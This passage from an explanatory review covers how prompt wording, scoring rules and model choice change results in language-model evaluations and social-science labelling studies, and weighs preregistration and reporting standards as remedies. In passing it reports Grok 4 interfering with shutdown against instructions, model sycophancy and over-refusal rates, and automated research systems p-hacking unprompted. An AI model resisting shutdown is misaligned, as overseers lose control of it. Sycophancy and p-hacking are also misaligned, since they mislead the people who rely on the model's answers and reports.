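Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote for themselves. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus included such details for half of the questions and Llama 4 for a quarter. This fits the opposite changes in their sycophancy, but DeepSeek included them most often (58%) and became only slightly more sycophantic. The analysis was exploratory, and questions that prompted a model to mention the user's politics may have been more likely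 to produce sycophantic answers anyway.

### Keywords, judges and a stray pronoun

A model's multiple-choice score can depend on how researchers extract the letter from its answer. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before settling on one. In one condition, counting the last letter it mentioned as its answer, instead of the first, raised its score on the bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%.

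The refusal benchmark has no answer letters to score, so a person or program must judge whether each reply refuses the request. Gringras had preregistered a language model as the judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule. The two methods agreed poorly on the same 11,622 replies (Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

According to Gringras, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests shifted by −14.2 points under the keyword rule but by +3.6 under the judge. A measure of agreement fell 28.6 points under the keyword rule and did not change under the judge. The rate at which sub-questions leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4% when the judge rescored them, and a division of the models into three types held up only in part. The fifth finding,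 a drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, held up, at 15.3 points by keyword and 13.7 by judge.

These comparisons assume the judge is correct, and the evidence for that is mixed. A second judge, Opus 4.6, gave the same verdict on 94.7% of a large sample of replies. In a smaller check, GPT-5.2 agreed with the original scores almost perfectly on bias and truthfulness, but only moderately on refusals (kappa 0.49). The choice of scorer clearly affects the results, but it is less certain how closely the judge's scores match what careful human readers would find.

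A specification curve covers only the choices that a researcher knows about and decides to vary, so some scoring errors would not show up in it. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolds, Gringras's program searched each reply for a capital letter and sometimes took the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. This error produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which fell to 15 points after a correction. The specification curve did not reveal the error, and Gringras found it by reading the replies.

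### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Researchers first documented how much small prompt changes can matter in ordinary accuracy tests. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. They tested models including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, usually with ten formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and one gap reached 76.

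Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported either model as better.

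Sclar and colleagues scored most answers by checking which option the model gave the highest probability. The gaps between prompt formats were larger when they required the start of the reply to match the expected answer, so at least some of the variation depended on the scoring.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods explain much of the variation in scores between prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

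They also calculated how well the ranking of models under one prompt matched the ranking under another, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because the last column adds three stronger commercial models and a ranking is easier to reproduce when some models are well ahead of the others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four similar models still depended heavily on the prompt after the scoring changed.

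A good fixed rule can produce rankings as consistent as a judge's. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and ranking consistency was 0.96 with both the software and the judge. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, not automatic scoring as such. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) keeps the probabilities but tries several paraphrases of each option, which reduced the score gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

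Better scoring reduces variation across prompts more in a model's average score than in its individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the model got 48% of the questions right with some of the 12 prompts and wrong with others. These differences did not come from a scoring rule, since people marked the answers. The average hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

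Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between prompt and example, meaning that a wording that helped with one question hurt with another. Few prompts were consistently best or worst. Most of this effect averages out in a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but an experiment with a single scenario, such as the shutdown test, has no other questions to average over.

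### Do stronger models vary less?

If prompt sensitivity is a weakness of poor models, it should fade as models improve. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern within a single model, Qwen-plus. When instructions were reworded, scores varied less for those with higher average scores, and the relationship was strong (R² = 0.70). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

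Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of it follows from the arithmetic of a scale with a maximum. If all eleven versions of an instruction score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one of them drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Some variants added irrelevant background, typing errors or deliberate vagueness, so not all of them were paraphrases. One model wrote all the answers, so the study compares instructions and cannot show whether stronger models are steadier. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2024) had earlier reported a similar link between high accuracy and low sensitivity.

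Several recent tests of leading models found little effect of wording. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the strongest models answered 97% to 99% of questions from the US law school entrance exam correctly, whether they received no extra instructions, an expert persona or a strict answer format. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five leading models ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each, and every model gave the same verdict on at least nine. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 pairs of prompts asking which of two things to deal with first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. None of the four models tested showed a reliable overall shift between the prompts in each pair.

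These results are weaker evidence than they look. If a model scores 98% under two prompts, rewording can have changed whether it was right on at most 4% of the questions, because it got only 2% wrong each time. For a model that scores 70% under both, the limit is 60%. Ten dilemmas are too few to estimate a rate of change, and an average can stay the same while individual answers reverse in both directions, as happened on GPQA Diamond. A fairer comparison would give each model questions that it gets right about half the time, then count how many answers change.

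Results for leading models appear less stable on tasks without a single correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine creatures from another planet and scores how far these depart from life on Earth. Correlations between model rankings under six wordings of one short prompt ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Judges scored the creatures, so rigid answer matching cannot explain the differences. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models abandon a position when challenged. The broad ranking of four models was stable, but individual verdicts agreed only moderately across paraphrases.

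Some evidence points the other way. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a recorded action follows an instruction, and the larger ones tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. Sonnet 4.6 was also the most context-sensitive model on most measures in the comparisons of countries and lives.

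A model with a high safety score could still score much lower under a different scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 had the highest overall safety scores in Gringras's direct tests. Under map-reduce, Gemini gained 0.8 points, while Opus lost 15.5, more than any other model.

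## Text classification, where error rates can be counted

When a model's political score or its ranking of countries changes with the prompt, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare it with, but in text classification they often do. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label thousands of texts, for example to mark which sentences in a party manifesto are economically right-wing, and then use the labels in a statistical test. If people have already labelled the same texts, a researcher can run the test on both sets of labels and see whether the conclusions match. Repeating this over many tests shows how often the model's labels lead to false positives and how often they lead to false negatives, where the test misses an effect.

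Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research. They had 18 models, from small Llama versions to GPT-4o, label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They call any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt "LLM hacking", even when the error is accidental.

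### From labels to a false conclusion

One hypothesis of this kind is that tweets mentioning Trump are more likely than others to present content moderation (platforms' policing of what users post) as a problem. Baumann and colleagues tested such hypotheses with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx,

where p is the probability that a tweet gets the label "problem", and x is 1 if the tweet mentions Trump and 0 if it doesn't. If β is zero, the label is equally common in both groups.

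Suppose each group has 500 tweets, and people apply the label to 200 in each, so β is zero. With prompt A, a model correctly labels 180 of those 200 tweets in each group. It also wrongly applies the label to 30 of the other 300 tweets in the group that doesn't mention Trump, and to 75 of the other 300 in the group that does, perhaps because those tweets sound angrier. Prompt B gives the same results except that the 75 errors fall to 60.

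| Labels | "Problem" tweets mentioning Trump | Other "problem" tweets | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model, prompt A | 255 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Model, prompt B | 240 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.24 | 0.057 |

A researcher using prompt A would report that tweets about Trump are more critical of content moderation, while one using prompt B would report no significant difference. The model classifies 85.5% of the tweets correctly with prompt A and 87% with prompt B, so checking accuracy would hardly distinguish the two prompts.

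Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured gap between them. If the model labels 90% of the true cases and 10% of the others as positive in each group, a real gap of 10 points becomes 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points, and the test may miss it.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate search

Baumann and colleagues treated the result from the human labels as correct. They calculated one error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant effect and another for hypotheses where they did not, then averaged the two. This average error rate was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. It ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying the ideology of tweets.

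These figures describe a researcher who picks one specification (here, a model and a prompt) without looking at the result. A researcher who wants a particular wrong answer can try them all. The table compares the average error rate of a single specification with the share of hypotheses for which at least one specification gave that error:

| Wrong conclusion | One specification, all 18 models | Search, all 18 models | One specification, seven strongest models | Search, seven strongest models |
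|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect where human labels show none | 29% | 94.4% | 27% | 69.7% |
| No effect where human labels show one | 39% | 98.1% | 33% | 68.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 8% | 68% | 5% | 20% |

Much of a search's power, especially its power to reverse an effect, comes from the weaker models. Using them could draw questions from a reviewer, who might ask why a researcher had chosen a model with 1 billion parameters when better ones were available. Even a search restricted to the seven strongest models could find a false positive for more than two thirds of the hypotheses where there was no effect.

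The specifications tended to fail on the same hypotheses. If each of the 35 specifications (seven models with five prompts each) had an independent 27% chance of a false positive, at least one would almost always produce one, but for 30% of these hypotheses none did.

Asking for a second prompt or model gives little protection if the researcher can choose that prompt or model after seeing the results. Vaccaro described this as an illusion of robustness. Among the seven strongest models, a researcher could search and find the same false positive under at least two prompts for 59% of the hypotheses, and in at least two models for 61%.

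The size of an effect was less reliable than its direction. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference between groups was off by 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of those from human labels.

### Why the prompt seemed to matter so little

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion, using a regression on 1.4 million results. They report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance:

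| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether the test found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Differences between tasks and models in how much accuracy matters | 2.0% |
| Prompt (with or without examples, short or detailed) | 0.1% |

Wording could still matter. The regression included only two features of the prompt, whether it contained examples and how detailed it was, and did not compare paraphrases. All the predictors together explained 15.4% of the variance, so any effect of paraphrasing that did not work through accuracy would be in the unexplained 84.6%.

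The regression also includes accuracy as a separate predictor, but accuracy depends partly on the prompt. On average, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 percentage points in accuracy. If a better prompt prevents a false conclusion by making the labels more accurate, the regression counts this as an effect of accuracy, not of the prompt. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably hides part of the prompt's effect.

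A choice can change every result and still have an eta-squared of zero, so even a regression that included every paraphrase could attribute only a tiny share of the variance to wording. Suppose prompt A leads to the wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses, and prompt B on a different 30. The prompt's share of the variance is zero, but someone who sees both results before choosing a prompt could report a wrong conclusion on any of the 60. Errors that balance out over hundreds of hypotheses don't protect a single study, which usually tests only a few.

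When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive in nearly 70% of cases. Card attributes this mainly to the fixed threshold, not to language models. If the human labels give p = 0.051, almost any change that slightly widens the gap between the groups will make the result significant.

Results far from the threshold were less likely to be wrong, but still often were. A very small p-value from a model's labels is therefore only weak evidence that a result is correct, because systematic errors like those under prompt A produce smaller p-values as the number of texts grows.

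### Doubts about the human labels and the hypotheses

Card found both this study and a similar one by Eddie Yang and colleagues convincing overall. Card's first objection is to treating human labels as the truth. Their quality varies, and some of the data sets come from papers arguing that models label texts better than people do. If those papers are right, some of the "false positives" may be correct. Baumann and colleagues accept this limitation, but point out that a researcher can still get different conclusions from the same texts by changing the specification.

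Baumann and colleagues also report results that suggest many of the false positives were close calls. They tested whether the coefficient from the model's labels differed significantly from the one from human labels. For GPT-4o, it did in 45% of false positives and 61% of missed effects. In the remaining cases, only one of the two coefficients was significant, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

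Card's second objection is that many of the hypotheses were artificial. About 48% grouped the texts by information that came with them, such as the author's gender or party, but the rest grouped them by length, at random or by whether they contained a certain word. A word that defines the groups can also influence the model's labels, as "Trump" might in the example above, so hypotheses based on such words may produce more false positives than researchers' own questions would. Card also expects that a large, well-known effect, such as the polarisation between Republicans and Democrats, would be much harder to hide with good models and sensible prompts.

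Card would have made more use of the random splits. Two randomly chosen groups of texts have no systematic difference, so any significant result is a false positive, whether or not the human labels are accurate. If a researcher chooses a single specification in advance, the false-positive rate should be about 5% however poor the model's labels are, because the model's errors cannot depend on a random grouping. If the researcher instead tries every specification and keeps the best, the rise above 5% would show the effect of searching alone. The published 94.4% combines that effect with the effect of systematic labelling errors.

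The finding that risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed is also weak. The data imply that people agreed perfectly on most of the tasks, which Card finds hard to believe. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement on the remaining texts had to be perfect. Those texts are also easier to label than the ones in an ordinary study, so error rates could be higher in practice.

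### Changing only the model, or only the prompt

Yang and colleagues used 15 models to relabel the texts from 14 political science studies published between 2018 and 2025. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, a set of reading notes on their paper, reports that the new labels changed the original conclusion 37% of the time. According to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, from the same collection of notes, a conclusion counted as changed if the estimate's sign or statistical significance differed. In some cases, changing only the model, with the same prompt and texts, moved the estimate from strongly negative to strongly positive.

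The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean, but Card describes the estimates as generally clustered with some extreme outliers, which can greatly increase a standard deviation. The sign may therefore be in doubt less often than this ratio suggests. Some of the original labels came from older classification software, not people (Yang, 2025), so the 37% is a rate of disagreement with published results and not strictly an error rate.

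The models agreed more with the original labels, and with one another, when the texts contained explicit evidence for the label than when the label required an inference. Models also tend to depart from the original labels on tasks where they disagree with one another, so a researcher can use disagreement among several models as a rough warning before collecting any human labels.

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. Three Llama 3.1 models classified 816 biomedical papers as mainly a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li used these labels to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. With the original prompt, the labels from the 70-billion-parameter model gave a coefficient of −0.446 (p = 0.009), or about 36% fewer citations for technical advances.

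| Prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.446 | 0.009 |
| Options reordered, first version | −0.268 | 0.076 |
| Options reordered, second version | −0.396 | 0.010 |
| Options rotated along with their letters, first version | −0.341 | 0.026 |
| Options rotated along with their letters, second version | −0.322 | 0.041 |
| Question reversed | −0.071 | 0.690 |

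With the reversed prompt, the model had to identify which items were not the main contribution, choosing from pairs of categories. The effect nearly disappeared, but this question is harder than the original, and a model that misses the word "not" will get it wrong. The four reorderings are a fairer test of robustness. The coefficient stayed negative in all four but lost significance at the 5% level in one, and the estimated shortfall in citations ranged from 24% to 33%.

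The choice of model mattered at least as much. With the original prompt, neither the 8-billion nor the 405-billion-parameter model gave a significant coefficient. The smallest model gave one under three of the five altered prompts, and the largest did not give one under any of them. A researcher with access to all three models could have reported either a clear citation penalty for technical advances or no detectable one.

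### How much a sample of human labels helps

Researchers can label some of the texts by hand and use them to check or correct the model. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of doing this. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false-positive rate at 30% or more. When they ran the test on 100 human-labelled texts alone, the rate was about 10%. Two statistical methods that use the human sample to estimate and remove the model's errors also greatly reduced false positives, but their rate of missing real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were mixed without correction.

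With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. Card was surprised that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, since in theory they should do better.

The comparison favours the human samples, however, because Baumann and colleagues drew them from the same labels that defined the correct conclusion. A sample could contain up to 70% of those labels. If the annotators had made a systematic mistake, the sample would have repeated it and its conclusion would still have counted as correct. The false-positive rate with 100 texts was low, but a sample that small will miss most modest effects.

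## Preregistration, disclosure and testing on the next model

Checking a model's labels against human ones works only when people can supply the right answer. For other measurements, such as a model's political leaning, researchers can limit their own discretion by preregistering their prompts, models and analysis. Psychologists adopted preregistration after the failed replications of the 2010s, usually through online registries such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted.

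### What the researcher commits to

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. Each entry removes a particular opportunity for selection:

| What the researcher registers | Selection it blocks |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, limits on length and retries, date of access | Switching models or settings after seeing results |
| Full text of every prompt, including the system message and any worked examples | Rewording after seeing results |
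| Number of pilot prompts, models tried, and whether pilot results shaped the hypotheses | Hiding the search that led to the registered prompt |
| Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Choosing the measure that turns out significant |
| Treatment of refusals and unreadable replies | Dropping or keeping replies according to their effect |
| Prompt and version of any model used as a judge | Rescoring with a more favourable judge |
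| Every prompt and model in a robustness check, and the rule for combining results | Reporting only the ones that agree |

In the expertise experiment, the direction of the effect depended on whether the researcher dropped refusals or counted them. Preregistering a rule for refusals would have prevented the researcher from choosing between the two results, though it wouldn't have shown which rule was better.

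Researchers can still let the design depend on pilot data if they specify the rule in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they commit to lengthening the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to using harder items if it is above 90%. They can also depart from the plan later if they disclose and justify the change.

The pilot history matters more in experiments on language models than in experiments on people. Suppose a psychologist tries 20 versions of a study in which nothing has any effect, and registers the one that looked best. The lucky result will usually disappear with new participants. But a prompt can have a real effect of its own, which will recur in the next run. In the earlier example, the best of 20 prompts gave an effect of about 9 points even though the average across prompts was zero. If the researcher registers that prompt and collects 10,000 new replies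 per condition from the same model, the effect will again be about 9 points. The registered study is a valid test of that prompt, but because the prompt was selected for its result, readers can judge how much to discount the effect only if they know how many prompts were piloted.

### Cheap runs and private searches

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doubted that registration would work. Horton had used GPT-3 in place of people in four economics experiments, for about $50 in total. Horton argued that a registry works for conventional experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost, but that the benefit is hard to see when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". Horton preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, where anyone can copy the code, insert their own access key and rerun the experiment with different framings.

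Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the low cost, arguing that registration must now restrain researchers as expense once did. Meta-analysis, which combines the results of published studies, offers a precedent. It costs almost nothing, yet researchers now widely endorse registries for such reviews because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing studies and outcomes.

Vaccaro is right that preregistration is needed, but Horton's objection about enforcement still holds, because a researcher can finish the whole experiment and register it a minute later. Vaccaro's template asks for the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher can lie in both. Vaccaro concedes this, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. The record will do more to help honest researchers, who might otherwise forget how many wordings they tried.

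Open code, Horton's alternative, leaves the search for other prompts to readers. As Vaccaro points out, reviewers have deadlines and other researchers have to pay for their own runs, so often nobody does it. A later version of Horton's paper names "prompt hacking" as a risk and recommends that the original researchers report results under many variations of the prompt, as well as publish their code. For an experiment on whether it is fair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, this meant changing the temperature and the context, and translating the prompt into other languages and back.

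Another objection is that any single registered prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts this and answers it with the registered multiverse. Researchers could combine its results using a specification curve, a pooled average or the worst case, and their choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the effect averages 4 points over 20 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is more than three standard errors above zero, but the lowest of the 20 would be about −5. A researcher who registered pooling would therefore report a positive effect, while one who registered the worst case would report that the finding failed.

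### Twenty teams, twenty registered prompts

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a philosophical paper about psychology, medicine and economics, Maziarz (2026) argues that the literature would still fill up with contradictory results even if every researcher followed their registered plan exactly. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results depend on small design decisions, so teams have a reason to register designs unlike those already published, in the hope of a novel result. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

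This argument would apply well to language model experiments. If an intervention has no effect under any design, 20 teams testing at the 5% level should produce about one false positive between them. But if each team registers a different prompt, the effects across prompts average zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each team collects 10,000 replies per condition, about 16 of the 20 teams will find a significant effect, roughly half in each direction. Each team will have reported accurately on its own prompt, even though the average effect across prompts is zero.

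Maziarz suggests several alternatives, including multiverse analysis, which researchers can combine with registration. If each team registered 20 prompts drawn from the same population and tested the average across prompts, only about one team in 20 would report an effect. So the objection is strong against registering a single prompt but much weaker against registering a sample of prompts.

Maziarz also finds mixed evidence on how well registration works in practice. In economics, detailed analysis plans seem to reduce p-hacking. But in one review, about half of the preregistered psychology experiments omitted some of their registered hypotheses. Observers of a Dutch clinical trial saw researchers make some decisions without considering any alternative, and researchers can't register choices they haven't noticed. Gringras's experiment contained an unnoticed choice of this kind, a scoring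 program that misread the pronoun "I" as an answer letter.

### Committing before the model exists

In psychology, preregistration works partly because the data do not exist yet. Researchers can query a released language model before registering a study, so Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that they commit to testing on a model that has not been released. A researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with eligibility criteria for future models, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

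The definition of the next model has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could wait for a favourable model. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid outputs. The plan should also cover what happens if a developer launches a new family.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No intervention took place between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

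Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under 11 configurations. Some changed the wording, for instance by suggesting that polished prose might indicate AI or that people often choose healthier food on a follow-up day. Others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in at least 53% of pairs. Then they checked whether the configuration met the same threshold on the next model released.

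| Task | Hacked configurations | Failed on the next model | Blocking rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |

The rate stayed at 60% or more when the hypothetical researcher registered the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had succeeded most often so far. It was at least 50% when eligible models came from a single provider, though some of those samples were small.

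Many of these hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration passed the diary threshold, and 27% of the hacked ones passed it again on the next model. A configuration that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work again. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59%, which only two of the 44 reached. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower bar to detect small shifts, but we can learn little from the test about a prompt that produces a large and stable error. There is some evidence of stable errors in the peer reviews, where 26% of hacked configurations worked again, compared with about 12% of all configurations.

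Committing in advance still made a large difference. A researcher free to try all 11 configurations could have passed the diary threshold on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable results. Waiting for a newer model without committing in advance would not have helped much, because at least one configuration worked on four of the six models released after the registration.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible release was Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had been hacked on the preceding model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The failures were five of the six food diary hacks and the only peer review hack. Six out of seven is compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, but starting from GPT-5.3 instead would have given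 five failures out of five.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether testing on the next model would also screen out real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. An effect found with one model was about as likely to reappear with the next model as in a repeat run with the same one.

A researcher could evade the protocol by privately registering many configurations and reporting only the one that works on the next model. If 27% of hacked configurations carry over, the chance that at least one of five independent ones does is about 80%. This is harder to hide when AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate registrations and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Thomas and colleagues would also build the commitment into automated research systems, which other researchers have caught p-hacking without being told to.

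### Claims about a single model

The protocol assumes that researchers are using the model to measure something else. If people eat less on the second day, any competent model should be able to detect it from their diaries, so a result that disappears on the next model is suspect. A disposition, however, is a property of the model itself and can differ between models. Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in 72% of runs despite an instruction to allow it, while o3 did so in 2%. If researchers had registered the Grok 4 experiment and run it on another developer's next model, the rate they found would have neither confirmed nor refuted the claim about Grok 4.

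A claim that language models defer to experts, or that one company's models lean left, implies a prediction about models not yet released, so researchers can test it on the next model. For a claim about a single named model, the researcher could test the same model with new prompts. The researcher would register how many prompts the study will use and who will write them, and the writers would start only after registration. Nobody could tune the experiment in advance to prompts that did not yet exist, just as nobody could tune it to an unreleased model.

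### Reporting standards

Disclosure is less demanding than preregistration because researchers can complete a checklist after the study. For *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) started with 29 candidate items and kept those that more than two thirds of an expert panel voted to include. The final 14 cover the exact model version and date of access, the exact prompts, system-wide instructions, settings, human validation, any processing of the outputs and the sharing of code.

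The checklist's 14 items do not include the number of prompts the researcher tried. The reasons for the prompt's design and a comparison with other models did not reach the two-thirds threshold, and appear only as optional items in the online version. A researcher could therefore test 50 prompts, report the best one in full and complete the required checklist truthfully.

The checklist would still fill gaps in reporting. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published papers, found that researchers often leave out how they extracted answers from a model's replies. When they also don't report which replies they discarded, readers cannot judge whether the exclusions biased the result. The review also cautions that researchers who compare prompts find only the best of a small set that reflects their own intuitions.

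Crainic and colleagues built a specification curve from six choices that, they say, studies with simulated respondents usually leave undisclosed. They therefore propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard. Disclosing these choices would let others rebuild the reported specification and vary it, but it would not reveal which other specifications the researcher had already run.

### Leaving the model out

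Kosch and Feger's advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They argue that p-hacking misuses neutral statistical techniques, whereas a language model brings biases from its training, so even correct use cannot guarantee a valid result. They say researchers should use one only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks and no established method would do. In those cases, they recommend registering the prompts, recording every later change and repeating prompts over time to check that the outputs are stable.

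The text classification results give this view some support, since 1,000 human labels without a model led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model. But human coders have biases too, and the flexible analyses that Simmons and colleagues simulated involved no language model. The case for abstaining is weaker when a researcher can measure the model's errors against a sample of human labels. It cannot apply to research on the models themselves, because testing whether a model resists shutdown requires running it.

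### Cost and coverage

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | Keeping records | Unreported settings and exclusions | Prompts and models that the researcher tried and left out |
| Open code and raw outputs | Preparing files | Errors and fragile results, if someone looks for them | The search before the final version |
| Registering one prompt | Planning in advance | Changes made after seeing the main results | A prompt selected in a pilot, if the researcher hides the search |
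| Registering a set of prompts and a combining rule | Writing the prompts; the number of replies can stay the same | Reporting the best prompt in the set | A set chosen because its results agree |
| Registering for the next model | A second run and a wait, with a median of about 10 days | Results that depend on one model's quirks | Errors that models share |
| Avoiding models for data analysis | Human labour | All selection of prompts and models | Flexibility in the rest of the analysis |

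For most studies, preregistering a set of prompts gives the most benefit for the effort. Spreading the replies over 20 prompts costs about the same as using one, but gives a much more precise estimate of the average effect across prompts. When researchers use the model as a measuring instrument, waiting to test on the next release adds little burden, and a sample of human labels can catch errors that successive models share. A study of one model's disposition needs prompts that the researcher could not have tried on that model beforehand.
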